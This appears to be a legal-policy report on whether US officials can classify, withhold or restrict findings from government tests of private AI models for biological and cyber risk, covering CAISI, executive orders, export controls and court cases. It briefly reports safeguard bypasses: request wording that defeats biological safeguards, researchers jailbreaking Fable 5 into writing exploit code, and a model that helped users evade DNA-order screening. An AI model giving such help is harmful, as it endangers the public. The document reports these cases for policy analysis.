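CAISI began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Most of the relevant documents use the earlier name.

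The center tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to agree to give it access to major new models before and after release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose subjects include chemical and biological security. Its first members came from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies belonged by May 2026. Some of them have more power to classify information than the Commerce Department does.

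Official statements differ on how secret the work is. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 reorganization, assigned CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks that include biosecurity. Eleven months later, NIST announced that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, a stronger claim than NIST's.

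A classified environment is a room or computer network that the government has approved for handling classified information. Evaluators can work in one and still produce an unclassified report, and an official can classify a report that someone wrote in an ordinary office. The May announcement therefore shows that the agreements allow classified material in the tests, but it does not show that the results are classified.

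NIST described the agreements without publishing their text. The public doesn't know who owns the test questions and transcripts, whether a company may keep copies, which results CAISI must share with it, or whether either side has promised not to publish. Some of these terms could determine whether the government owns or controls a piece of information. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

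### Who has ordered classified tests

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of private AI models. Its section on testing does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the section does not authorize a licensing requirement.

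The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even confirm that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, among other things. The framework may cover more than cyber capabilities, but the published order does not require it to.

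Executive Order 14409 does not change the conditions for classification, but it is useful evidence of how the executive branch understands them, because a classified benchmark makes sense only if the government can classify its own assessment of a model it doesn't own.

The Biden administration gave the clearest public instruction to run classified biological tests in its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum, as published by the American Presidency Project, directed the government to "advance classified evaluations" of models' capacity to create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to plan the tests, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities that could run them. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody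 would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. This was a sensible precaution, since a foreign government that hears of secret American experiments on biological attack may not assume that they are tests of AI models.

For nuclear tests, the memorandum allowed the Energy Department to use Restricted Data and required it to recommend any corrective action needed to prevent disclosure of such data under the Atomic Energy Act. No comparable statute exists for biological information, so the instructions for biological tests cite none.

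On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. The public text does not mention biological testing, but it provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain an instruction on biological tests. In October the president created a task force whose remit includes biosecurity and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

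The rescission did not change agencies' power to classify test results. The 2024 memorandum had told agencies to run certain tests, but their power to classify the results came from Executive Order 13526. Officials can therefore classify a biological finding without a special directive, as long as they meet the order's four conditions.

### A hypothetical evaluation

Suppose a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model with its biological safeguards removed, along with the safeguarded version that it plans to sell. A team from CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security and an Energy Department laboratory writes 500 questions about producing and spreading a bacterial agent and runs them at the laboratory. The team concludes that the model is much more helpful than a search engine for one step of production, and that wording requests in a certain way defeats the safeguards. The developer's own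 staff ran a similar test a month earlier and reached much the same conclusions.

The table shows how the four conditions apply to each of the five items of information described earlier. The first condition does not distinguish between the items, because the same officials could decide whether to classify any of them.

| Item | 1. Authorized official | 2. Owned, produced or controlled by the government | 3. Listed category | 4. Damage an official can describe | Likely result |
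|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Available | Ordinarily no; a borrowed copy supports only a weak claim of control | Probably, as a system's capabilities | Plausible | Not classifiable |
| Company's own results | Available | Ordinarily no; the agency may control any copy it receives | Yes | Plausible if detailed | Company's file not classifiable; agency's copy arguable |
| Government questions and methods | Available | Yes, if federal employees or their contractors wrote them | Yes | Strong for questions that reveal critical steps or intelligence | Sensitive questions classifiable |
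| Transcripts | Available | Yes for the prompts; disputed for the replies | Yes | Strong for usable instructions, weak for textbook facts | Government's copy probably classifiable |
| Government finding | Available | Yes, produced by federal employees | Yes | Strong if specific | Classifiable |

The third condition excludes almost nothing here, because the order's categories are so broad. The other conditions need more explanation.

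### Which Commerce official could classify the finding

The Department of Commerce's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information* makes the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 the department's only basis for classifying information, apart from the Atomic Energy Act. The department's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists three officials who, as of December 2025, could classify information that was not already classified: the secretary, the director for security, and the deputy under secretary for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Nobody at NIST or CAISI is on the list.

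A CAISI biologist who gets an alarming result therefore has to send it to someone with the authority to classify it, and that person may know much less about bacteria than she does.

None of the three officials can classify anything above Secret. Disclosing a finding about a weapon capable of killing very large numbers of people might do enough damage to justify Top Secret. The Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010) designates the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, and the director of the White House science office, to classify at that level. In the example, two of those departments helped produce the finding and could classify it themselves. If CAISI had worked alone, Commerce could refer the finding to one of them.

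Commerce has good reason to keep the number of officials who can classify information small. The department's regulation limits delegations of this power to the minimum necessary and requires each official to have a "demonstrable and continuing need" for it. Evaluators who could classify their own work might also do so whenever they were nervous about it. But there are also reasons to give the power to someone at CAISI, since the center produces the findings, has the expertise to judge them and may need a decision before a model's release date. The secretary could delegate the power to CAISI's director in writing, up to the Secret level.

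Another solution would be a classification guide that covers AI tests. Commerce has a guide for its own staff, but it dates from October 2020, about three years before the AI Safety Institute was created. Unless the department has added to it, the guide is probably little help in deciding whether a model's refusal rate is Secret.

Evaluators can avoid needing a new classification decision from a Commerce official if they start with classified material. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security tells the team, in a Secret briefing, that a terrorist group has been trying to solve a particular production problem, and the team writes ten questions about it. Any document that reveals the group's interest is already classified, so a trained evaluator marks it Secret, which is called derivative classification. This may well be the most common way biological tests become classified, since the agencies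 on the taskforce contribute this kind of knowledge. But derivative classification protects only what the document reveals about the briefing. A sentence stating that the model scored 70 percent on the whole test would not become classified unless the score revealed the group's interest.

### "Produced by" the government

The government finding meets the second condition because the ownership-or-control test applies to the information, not the thing it describes. American analysts write classified estimates of the range of foreign missiles, which the United States does not own. The FDA's classified studies of private food companies' weaknesses, discussed earlier, are a closer comparison. In the example, the company supplied the model, and federal employees chose the questions, compared the model's answers with what a search engine offers, and judged how much the difference would matter to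 someone making a weapon.

The order gives officials authority over the measurement they produced, but not over the model. A lawyer for the company could object that the team merely measured a property the model already had, just as a federal employee who weighs a private car does not turn its weight into government information. That description of the test is fair, but as an argument against classification it would also rule out classifying nearly every intelligence report, since those reports record things that were true before the analyst wrote them down. The objection is stronger as an argument that officials have classified only the measurement.

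The company's earlier result ordinarily does not meet the same condition. The company's employees designed the test, and the company paid for it and had the result in its files before the government team wrote any questions. The order has no rule that private information becomes government information when a federal employee later discovers the same thing.

The government's best argument that it can classify the company's result is that the company produced it "for" the government. Developers know that CAISI is interested in biological risk, and they may design some tests with the agency in mind. This argument is weak on its own, for the reasons given earlier about a company's voluntary work. It would be much stronger if an unpublished term of the agreement required the company to run specified tests and hand over the results.

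Joint work is harder to assign to either the government or the company. The White House's June memorandum calls for partnerships with willing companies that may include "joint AI red-team exercises", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If a federal biologist and a company biologist write a report together, a federal employee has produced at least part of it, so an official could probably classify it. The company would still have a good claim to anything its biologist had already worked out alone.

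Test questions can also have mixed origins. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, has an agreement with CAISI that lets the two conduct research together. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses, and used it to evaluate about 30 models. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that the result gives officials "another tool" for assessing risk. Scale could be seen as having produced the questions for the government, or as having built a product for a market in which the government is one customer. Nobody had to decide which, because Scale announced the benchmark openly. A biological version that proved more sensitive could raise the question, and the answer would depend on the agreement's terms.

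The model itself has the weakest connection to the government. Officials could argue that they control the copy in the Energy Department's laboratory because they decide who may use it, but by that reasoning the government could classify a commercial program by installing it. The argument is stronger if the testers change the model. The 2024 memorandum said some nuclear tests were expected to include further training that might improve a model's performance, and biological testers could train models further too. If federal scientists train a borrowed model on the government's own data, they have produced something new, and an official could plausibly classify the altered weights. The company would still own the original, which contains none of the government's work.

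### Describing the damage

An official who wanted to classify the hypothetical finding could write, for example, that a foreign weapons program or terrorist group that read it would learn which model to use, which production step to ask about, and how to word the request before the developer has repaired the safeguard. That explanation is specific and connects the disclosure to an enemy. The official could also cite evidence of interest in misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

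The government would find it much harder to justify classifying a bare statement that the model "raises biological concerns". The statement would be of almost no use to a hostile reader, and many developers already say the same about their own products. The order bars classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, so the vaguest findings should usually stay unclassified.

The strongest argument against secrecy is that it also keeps the finding from people who could use it well. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified cyber benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that journalists, academic researchers and smaller companies will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that a developer's own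 staff may not know either if they lack clearances. The same would be true in biology, where hospitals and companies that sell synthetic DNA might also want to know what a new model can do. These are good policy reasons to publish as much as possible, but they carry less weight under the order, because its four conditions require officials to assess the damage from disclosure but not to balance it against the benefits.

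An official can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by setting it to end early. For example, the finding about wording could become unclassified once the developer fixes the safeguard. The finding about the production step might need to stay classified longer, particularly if someone could steal the model's weights.

Agencies can also withhold a finding from the public without classifying it. Hickok cites news reports from June 2026 that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments. If the news reports are accurate, the public would lose the same information as it would under classification, but no official would have had to identify damage to national security. Anyone could still request the unclassified assessment reports under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency might withhold parts under exemptions such as the one for trade secrets.

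### Transcripts from a private model

The transcripts are the hardest of the five items because of their mixed origin.

The government can argue that the model was its instrument. When an Army scientist photographs a bacterium through a commercial microscope, the Army has produced the photograph, and the microscope's manufacturer has no claim to it. Similarly, the model's replies in the transcript exist only because federal employees asked the questions, on a computer in a federal laboratory. *ACLU v. Department of Defense* also supports this argument, because the court let the government withhold its own records of what detainees had said, even though the detainees were the source of the facts.

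The company answers that a microscope contributes no knowledge of bacteria, whereas the model's replies draw on the training the company gave it, and a substantial part of their value comes from the company's work. Another user who asked a similar question the next day might get a similar answer with no federal employee involved. On this view, the government produced only the questions and received the replies.

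The government has the better argument for its own copy. Even if the company is right about who produced the replies, the agency lawfully holds a record of an official test, and its claim of control is at least as strong as the one the court accepted for the detainees' statements. The company's point matters more once the model is released. If a customer then asks it the same question, the new reply is not a copy of the classified transcript, and the government had no part in producing it.

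It is less clear whether the government could classify a transcript on the company's servers. If the team had tested the model over the internet, the company might have a log of the government's prompts and the model's replies. The log is a private record, but unlike the record of the company's earlier test, it contains some information that federal employees produced. An official could therefore make a serious argument that the prompts are classifiable wherever they are stored. Running the test inside a federal laboratory avoids this dispute if the company never receives a copy of the transcript.

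Some of the replies in the transcripts may also meet the fourth condition while others do not. One reply might explain how to solve the production problem, and another might repeat a paragraph found in standard microbiology textbooks. Disclosing the textbook paragraph would do no damage that the agency could describe, regardless of who produced it. It would be hard to defend classifying all 500 replies as Secret because a few were dangerous, unless the agency could show that the whole set revealed something the harmless replies did not reveal on their own.

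### A finding that matches a published score

Suppose the developer publishes a safety report stating that its model scored 68 percent on a test of specialist biological knowledge. CAISI runs the same test and records a score of 67 percent. Federal employees produced the second score, so it meets the ownership-or-control test, but it is hard to explain what damage its disclosure could cause when the first score is on the company's website.

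An official could argue that it matters whether a result comes from the government or the company. A foreign weapons program may suspect that the company exaggerated its model's abilities to impress customers, and a government result removes some of that doubt. The court in the ACLU case also accepted that the government could withhold its records even though similar accounts had leaked.

But the ACLU case involved a leaked Red Cross report, and here the model's owner has deliberately published the score. No one is better placed than the owner to know how the model performs, and a reader who doubts the company can often test the released model. An enemy would learn almost nothing from a one-percentage-point difference between the company's score and the government's. When the government's finding is only a score that matches the company's, the argument for leaving it unclassified is clearly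 stronger.

The balance changes if the government's result reveals more. CAISI might reach the same total but also identify the questions on which the model did best. Unlike the total, that breakdown could help an attacker. Or CAISI might get 88 percent because its testers found a better way to question the model. The gap between the two scores would then be new information, and a description of the method would be even more sensitive.

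A large gap between the government's result and the developer's published score would also make the developer look careless or dishonest. Officials could not classify the result to prevent that embarrassment, but they could classify the better method of questioning if they honestly feared its misuse. They would have difficulty justifying secrecy about the mere fact that the published score was too low, since that fact would be of little use to an attacker and would give customers good reason to be careful.

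### A compilation of unclassified results

Suppose each of CAISI's evaluations produced only scores that officials considered harmless, and an analyst then combined them into a chart ranking every model by how well it helped with each stage of making a weapon. The chart would save an attacker from having to compare the models himself.

The ranking appears to reveal the kind of new connection that lets officials classify a compilation, especially if the analyst used expert judgment to match scores to stages of production. That judgment would be a federal employee's work and would not appear in a list of scores.

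The case for classifying the chart is weaker if all the scores are public and each test's name makes its subject obvious, because a reader could then assemble the same chart in an afternoon. Private evaluators also compare models, as Scale did when it ran its chemistry questions on about 30 of them. An official would need to show that the chart does more than save readers time. It probably does if some of the scores are unpublished, or if matching tests to stages of production takes rare expertise.

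The Department of Commerce's guidance on derivative classification requires derivative classifiers to work from existing classified sources or an authorized guide. If every source is unclassified and no guide covers the combination, a trained evaluator could not mark the chart Secret on their own, even though the guidance discusses compilations. One of the three authorized officials would have to make the decision.

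### The claim that testing is basic research

A scientist who opposed classification could argue that measuring a model's capabilities is basic research, which cannot be classified under the order unless it is clearly related to national security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which specializes in measurement. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described the center's work in the May announcement as "independent, rigorous measurement science".

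This argument fails for the hypothetical finding. Even if the test is basic research, it is clearly related to national security, because agencies ran it to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The rest of Fall's sentence connects the measurements to AI's "national security implications", and an official could quote it to support classification.

The claim is stronger for the methods behind the test. Suppose a CAISI statistician finds that a common way of scoring long answers overrates models that write fluently, and shows this with questions about history and geology. The finding would improve tests of every subject, including biology. It relates only indirectly to national security, and disclosing it would not help anyone make a weapon. Officials should leave it unclassified even if the statistician found the problem while working on the biological evaluation.

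Some work falls between these cases. A paper on measuring how much models help novices in a laboratory might contain general advice on experimental design, which looks like basic research. It might also have an appendix of the tasks on which novices improved most, which looks like a list of obstacles that a model removes. The order requires agencies to mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified, so an official worried about the appendix could classify it and let the scientists publish the rest.

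## 2026: how far a classified finding binds the company whose model was tested

When an official classifies the finding in the hypothetical evaluation, the restrictions apply first to the government's document. The restrictions on the developer depend on whether its employees read that document, what they signed beforehand, and what the company already knew.

### How a company gets to see a classified finding

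Before CAISI can share a classified finding with the developer's safety team, each reader needs a clearance. The government generally gives clearances only to U.S. citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. To keep the document on its premises, the company also needs a facility clearance, which a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor. The company must disclose foreign ownership, obtain clearances for certain senior managers, appoint a security officer, and use approved safes and computers. These requirements are part of the National Industrial Security Program. Its rules, set out in eCFR (2020), the government's online edition of its regulations, cover classified information that contractors receive or develop.

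A company without a facility clearance could send a few cleared employees to read the finding in a government building. But they couldn't take notes back to the office or tell an uncleared engineer why she should change a safeguard.

The Obama administration's order directs officials, whenever practicable, to put classified details in a separate addendum or prepare an unclassified version. CAISI could, for example, tell the developer which wording of requests to block without revealing the production step involved or the terrorist group interested in it. In an emergency, an agency head can also authorize disclosure to people without clearances if that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A terrorist group's active use of the flaw would probably qualify, but a worrying test score would not.

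Each employee signs a nondisclosure agreement before reading the finding. In the standard form, provided by the General Services Administration (GSA, 2023), signers promise that they "will never divulge classified information" to unauthorized people. The promise continues after they leave the company, and they assign to the government any money they earn by breaking the agreement. It binds only the people who sign it. The company has separate duties under its own security agreement with the government.

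Anthropic may already have faced a version of this problem. In June 2026 a U.S. official told AP that the company and intelligence agencies had tested its Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems. The official said the model identified vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The location of those vulnerabilities is the government's secret, and any cleared employee who learned it must protect it. But Anthropic knew from its own work that Mythos was skilled at finding vulnerabilities in general, and has discussed this publicly.

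### Criminal penalties

No single American law prohibits every disclosure of classified information. Prosecutors mostly rely on the Espionage Act, which predates the modern classification system and covers "information relating to the national defense". A person who willfully gives such information to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. If the person shares knowledge rather than a document, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Another law punishes government employees and contractors who knowingly take classified material to an unauthorized place and intend to keep it there.

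The Espionage Act can also apply to people who never signed an agreement. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists, neither of whom had a clearance, with conspiring to pass on defense information that officials had given them. The trial judge let the case proceed but set a strict standard for proving the men's intent, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009. An uncleared manager who hears about a classified finding from a colleague therefore can't assume she is free to post it online.

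A company that discovered the same fact itself faces much less legal risk. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court in New York reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aviation industry. He had compiled them from magazines, company literature and conversations with people in the business. The court reasoned that people could lawfully share information that the military had never thought it necessary to withhold. The comparison is imperfect because an unpublished safety test is less accessible than a magazine. The company's position might also weaken if officials had formally asked it to keep the result secret.

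### The same fact from two sources

The regulation for cleared contractors distinguishes their own discoveries from what they learn from the government. According to the eCFR's *Classification*, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received and also satisfies the ownership-or-control test. A contractor that thinks its discovery should be classified must protect it and send it to an interested agency. The contractor can still mark the work as proprietary unless the work is based on government material.

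The developer's test from a month before the evaluation meets neither condition. If the developer's engineers wrote a memo after the briefing that explained the old result in light of the terrorist group's interest, they would have to mark the part about that interest as classified, because it repeats something the government told them.

NASA's regulation *Proprietary information* reflects the same limit. If NASA declines to support a contractor's proposal but thinks it would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", officials should ordinarily explain to the contractor why protecting it would be appropriate. The regulation does not let them classify the proposal merely because it is sensitive.

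Courts have drawn a similar line in cases about prepublication review, under which current and former officials submit their writings to the government before publishing them. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court in Richmond enforced a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement, but only for classified information he had learned in his job that was not already public. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the appeals court in Washington allowed the CIA to censor secrets a former officer had learned through his job, but not unclassified material or information from public sources.

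A person can be required to submit a manuscript for review even if it contains nothing secret. Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him to give up his profits because he had broken his agreement. The standard nondisclosure form does not expressly require prepublication review, but the form for especially sensitive intelligence does. If a company's employees sign the second form, its safety reports may need the government's approval.

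People who learn a secret from the government can also remain bound to protect it after others know it. In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York held that the former CIA officer Valerie Plame Wilson could not publish certain dates of her service, even though a letter containing them was in the Congressional Record. Similarly, the contractor regulation requires companies to keep protecting leaked information until the government tells them otherwise.

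None of these cases involved a person who knew a fact before the government told her. Under *Marchetti*'s reasoning, an engineer should be free to repeat what her company's test found. She should not add that the government reached the same conclusion, because she learned that only from the classified document. She may also have to prove that she knew the company's result before she learned the government's. A dated record of the company's test would help, and so would separating the people who attend the briefing from those who write the public safety report.

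Tests that the company runs after the briefing are harder to classify correctly. If officials told the engineer which production step to examine, her result may reveal what they told her, even if the company paid for the whole experiment. If a colleague who knew nothing of the briefing had already planned the same test, the company would have a good argument that its result was independent.

A cleared company can challenge a classification it considers improper, but the procedure is slow. If the agency does not answer a formal challenge within 60 days, the company can ask the office that supervises its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the interagency panel. The company must protect the information while it waits, and the wait could easily be longer than the time left before a model's release.

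### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

A private evaluator can produce the same kind of finding without any of these duties. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2.

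The model scored about 61 percent on a difficult virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. Its results on other biological tests were mixed, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in capability. The most important result came from a test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could still apply the advice to a harmful sequence. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, as the versions with full production safeguards had done throughout.

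If CAISI's employees had run this test, officials could have tried to classify the 2.1 percent figure before OpenAI fixed the problem. They had no authority to classify SecureBio's result, assuming SecureBio did the work only for OpenAI and used no government secrets.

Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the Invention Secrecy Act applied, so a court order against publication would have been a prior restraint with no secrecy statute to support it. OpenAI had the most practical power to keep the results private, because it controlled access to the unreleased model and could have required confidentiality in return for it. Officials could also have asked SecureBio to wait, as they asked the journals in the H5N1 dispute. SecureBio might well have agreed while the flaw remained open, but by December that reason for delay had largely disappeared.

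### Protecting company data without classifying it

A company that gives an agency its test results usually wants the agency to keep them from competitors and the public. Several laws require or allow the agency to do this without classifying the results. These laws restrict the government's copy, so the company can still publish its own data.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information unless another law authorizes them to. An employee who breaks it can lose her job and spend up to a year in prison. The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Act, but they can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release their information.

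The Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption fits a developer's unpublished test results well, but it fits the government's finding less well because the agency produced the finding itself. Officials might still withhold parts of the finding that reveal what the company submitted.

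Federal laboratories and companies often work together under contracts called cooperative research and development agreements. Federal law also lets a laboratory protect results of research under such an agreement for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had the company supplied them. That could cover some of the government's own findings. Whether it applies to CAISI's tests depends on the form of CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers.

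The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results, including results on biological weapons. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If a company supplies information under the Act's investigative powers and asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. Congress has to renew these powers periodically.

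### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. It objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use them to evaluate competitors' products.

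The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. Neither that law nor the Trade Secrets Act guaranteed confidentiality before 1972. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could use and disclose the data but submitted them anyway in exchange for registration. The Court held that Monsanto could seek compensation after a disclosure but could not use the Fifth Amendment to block it.

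A developer that gives CAISI a secret training method under a written promise of confidentiality would therefore have a good claim if the agency published it. Its claim would be much weaker if the agreement allowed publication. If CAISI published only its own conclusion that a safeguard had failed, the developer might lose customers, but it would have difficulty arguing that the agency had taken its property unless the report revealed a trade secret.

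Suppression raises a different problem, because a company that can't publish a test result can still use it to improve its model, so the secret keeps much of its value. Courts usually judge restrictions on the use of property by their economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Under that test, a permanent ban on selling a model might be a taking, but a short ban probably would not. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking.

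### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials can restrict access to a model without making anything about it secret. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could do the same.

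On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs an export license. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, even one inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

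The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might assist foreign military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter poorly, because the letter covered nationals of every foreign country.

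A more basic objection is that a customer who uses a model over the internet may not be receiving an export, because the customer gets answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export control, and that a bill in Congress would give the department the power it claimed in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the models to compiled software. The department's rule on releases to foreigners within the United States excludes compiled software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

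The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities, but it is a strained reason for treating every foreign customer's question as a transfer of the model. Another theory is that particular answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone make a controlled item. The letter did not rely on that theory, which would probably support controls on certain answers better than a ban on every use.

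On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act, and whether other available models had the same capabilities (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, testified in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. A government finding can therefore lead to restrictions on a company that has never seen it.

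On June 26 the department eased the controls, allowing selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested the filter. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them.

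In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane was not a neutral observer, since it had represented Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the directive. Legion's case ended after Anthropic restored access, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so it did not settle whether the directive was lawful.

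### Export control and published information

The directive did not require an official to classify anything. Anthropic announced it the same day, criticized it and described the alleged flaw in general terms. If the government had shown Anthropic employees a classified finding about the flaw, they could not have discussed that finding so freely. But classifying the finding would not have stopped any customer from using the model.

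A biological finding could support a similar letter, perhaps with a stronger legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used these private letters to restrict exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department's rule on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, so it would suit a broad restriction better than the military intelligence rule did. The department would still have to explain why using a model over the internet is an export.

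Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology or software generally falls outside export control once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This exception has limits, including for some encryption software and files for printing guns. A company may therefore need a license to send a controlled technical report to one foreign colleague, but not to share the same report after publishing it.

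*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could have invoked this exception for Fable. The argument seems weak for the model itself, since the company sold access to Fable without publishing its weights. It is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, and for a public safety report like SecureBio's. The exception covers only unclassified information, so a company could not use it to publish the government's classified finding.

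## 2025 to 2026: proposals for a biological equivalent of Restricted Data

A developer that learns something alarming from its own biological tests can usually publish it, because no statute makes the result secret. Congress could pass a statute, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that makes certain biological information secret no matter who created it. As of December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to do this, although a little-noticed one may exist. The closest proposals would restrict AI research, protect warnings that companies give the government, limit access to pathogen data, or deal with nuclear secrets. Several other proposals would require companies to publish more about biological risk.

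### The nearest proposals

The proposal that most resembles the Atomic Energy Act concerns research on AI itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how Congress could let certain agencies classify research on advanced AI, including work by scientists outside government. Publishing classified research would bring penalties like those for disclosing other secrets, and scientists could release their findings once the government declassified them. A separate licensing system would decide which models companies could release. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science.

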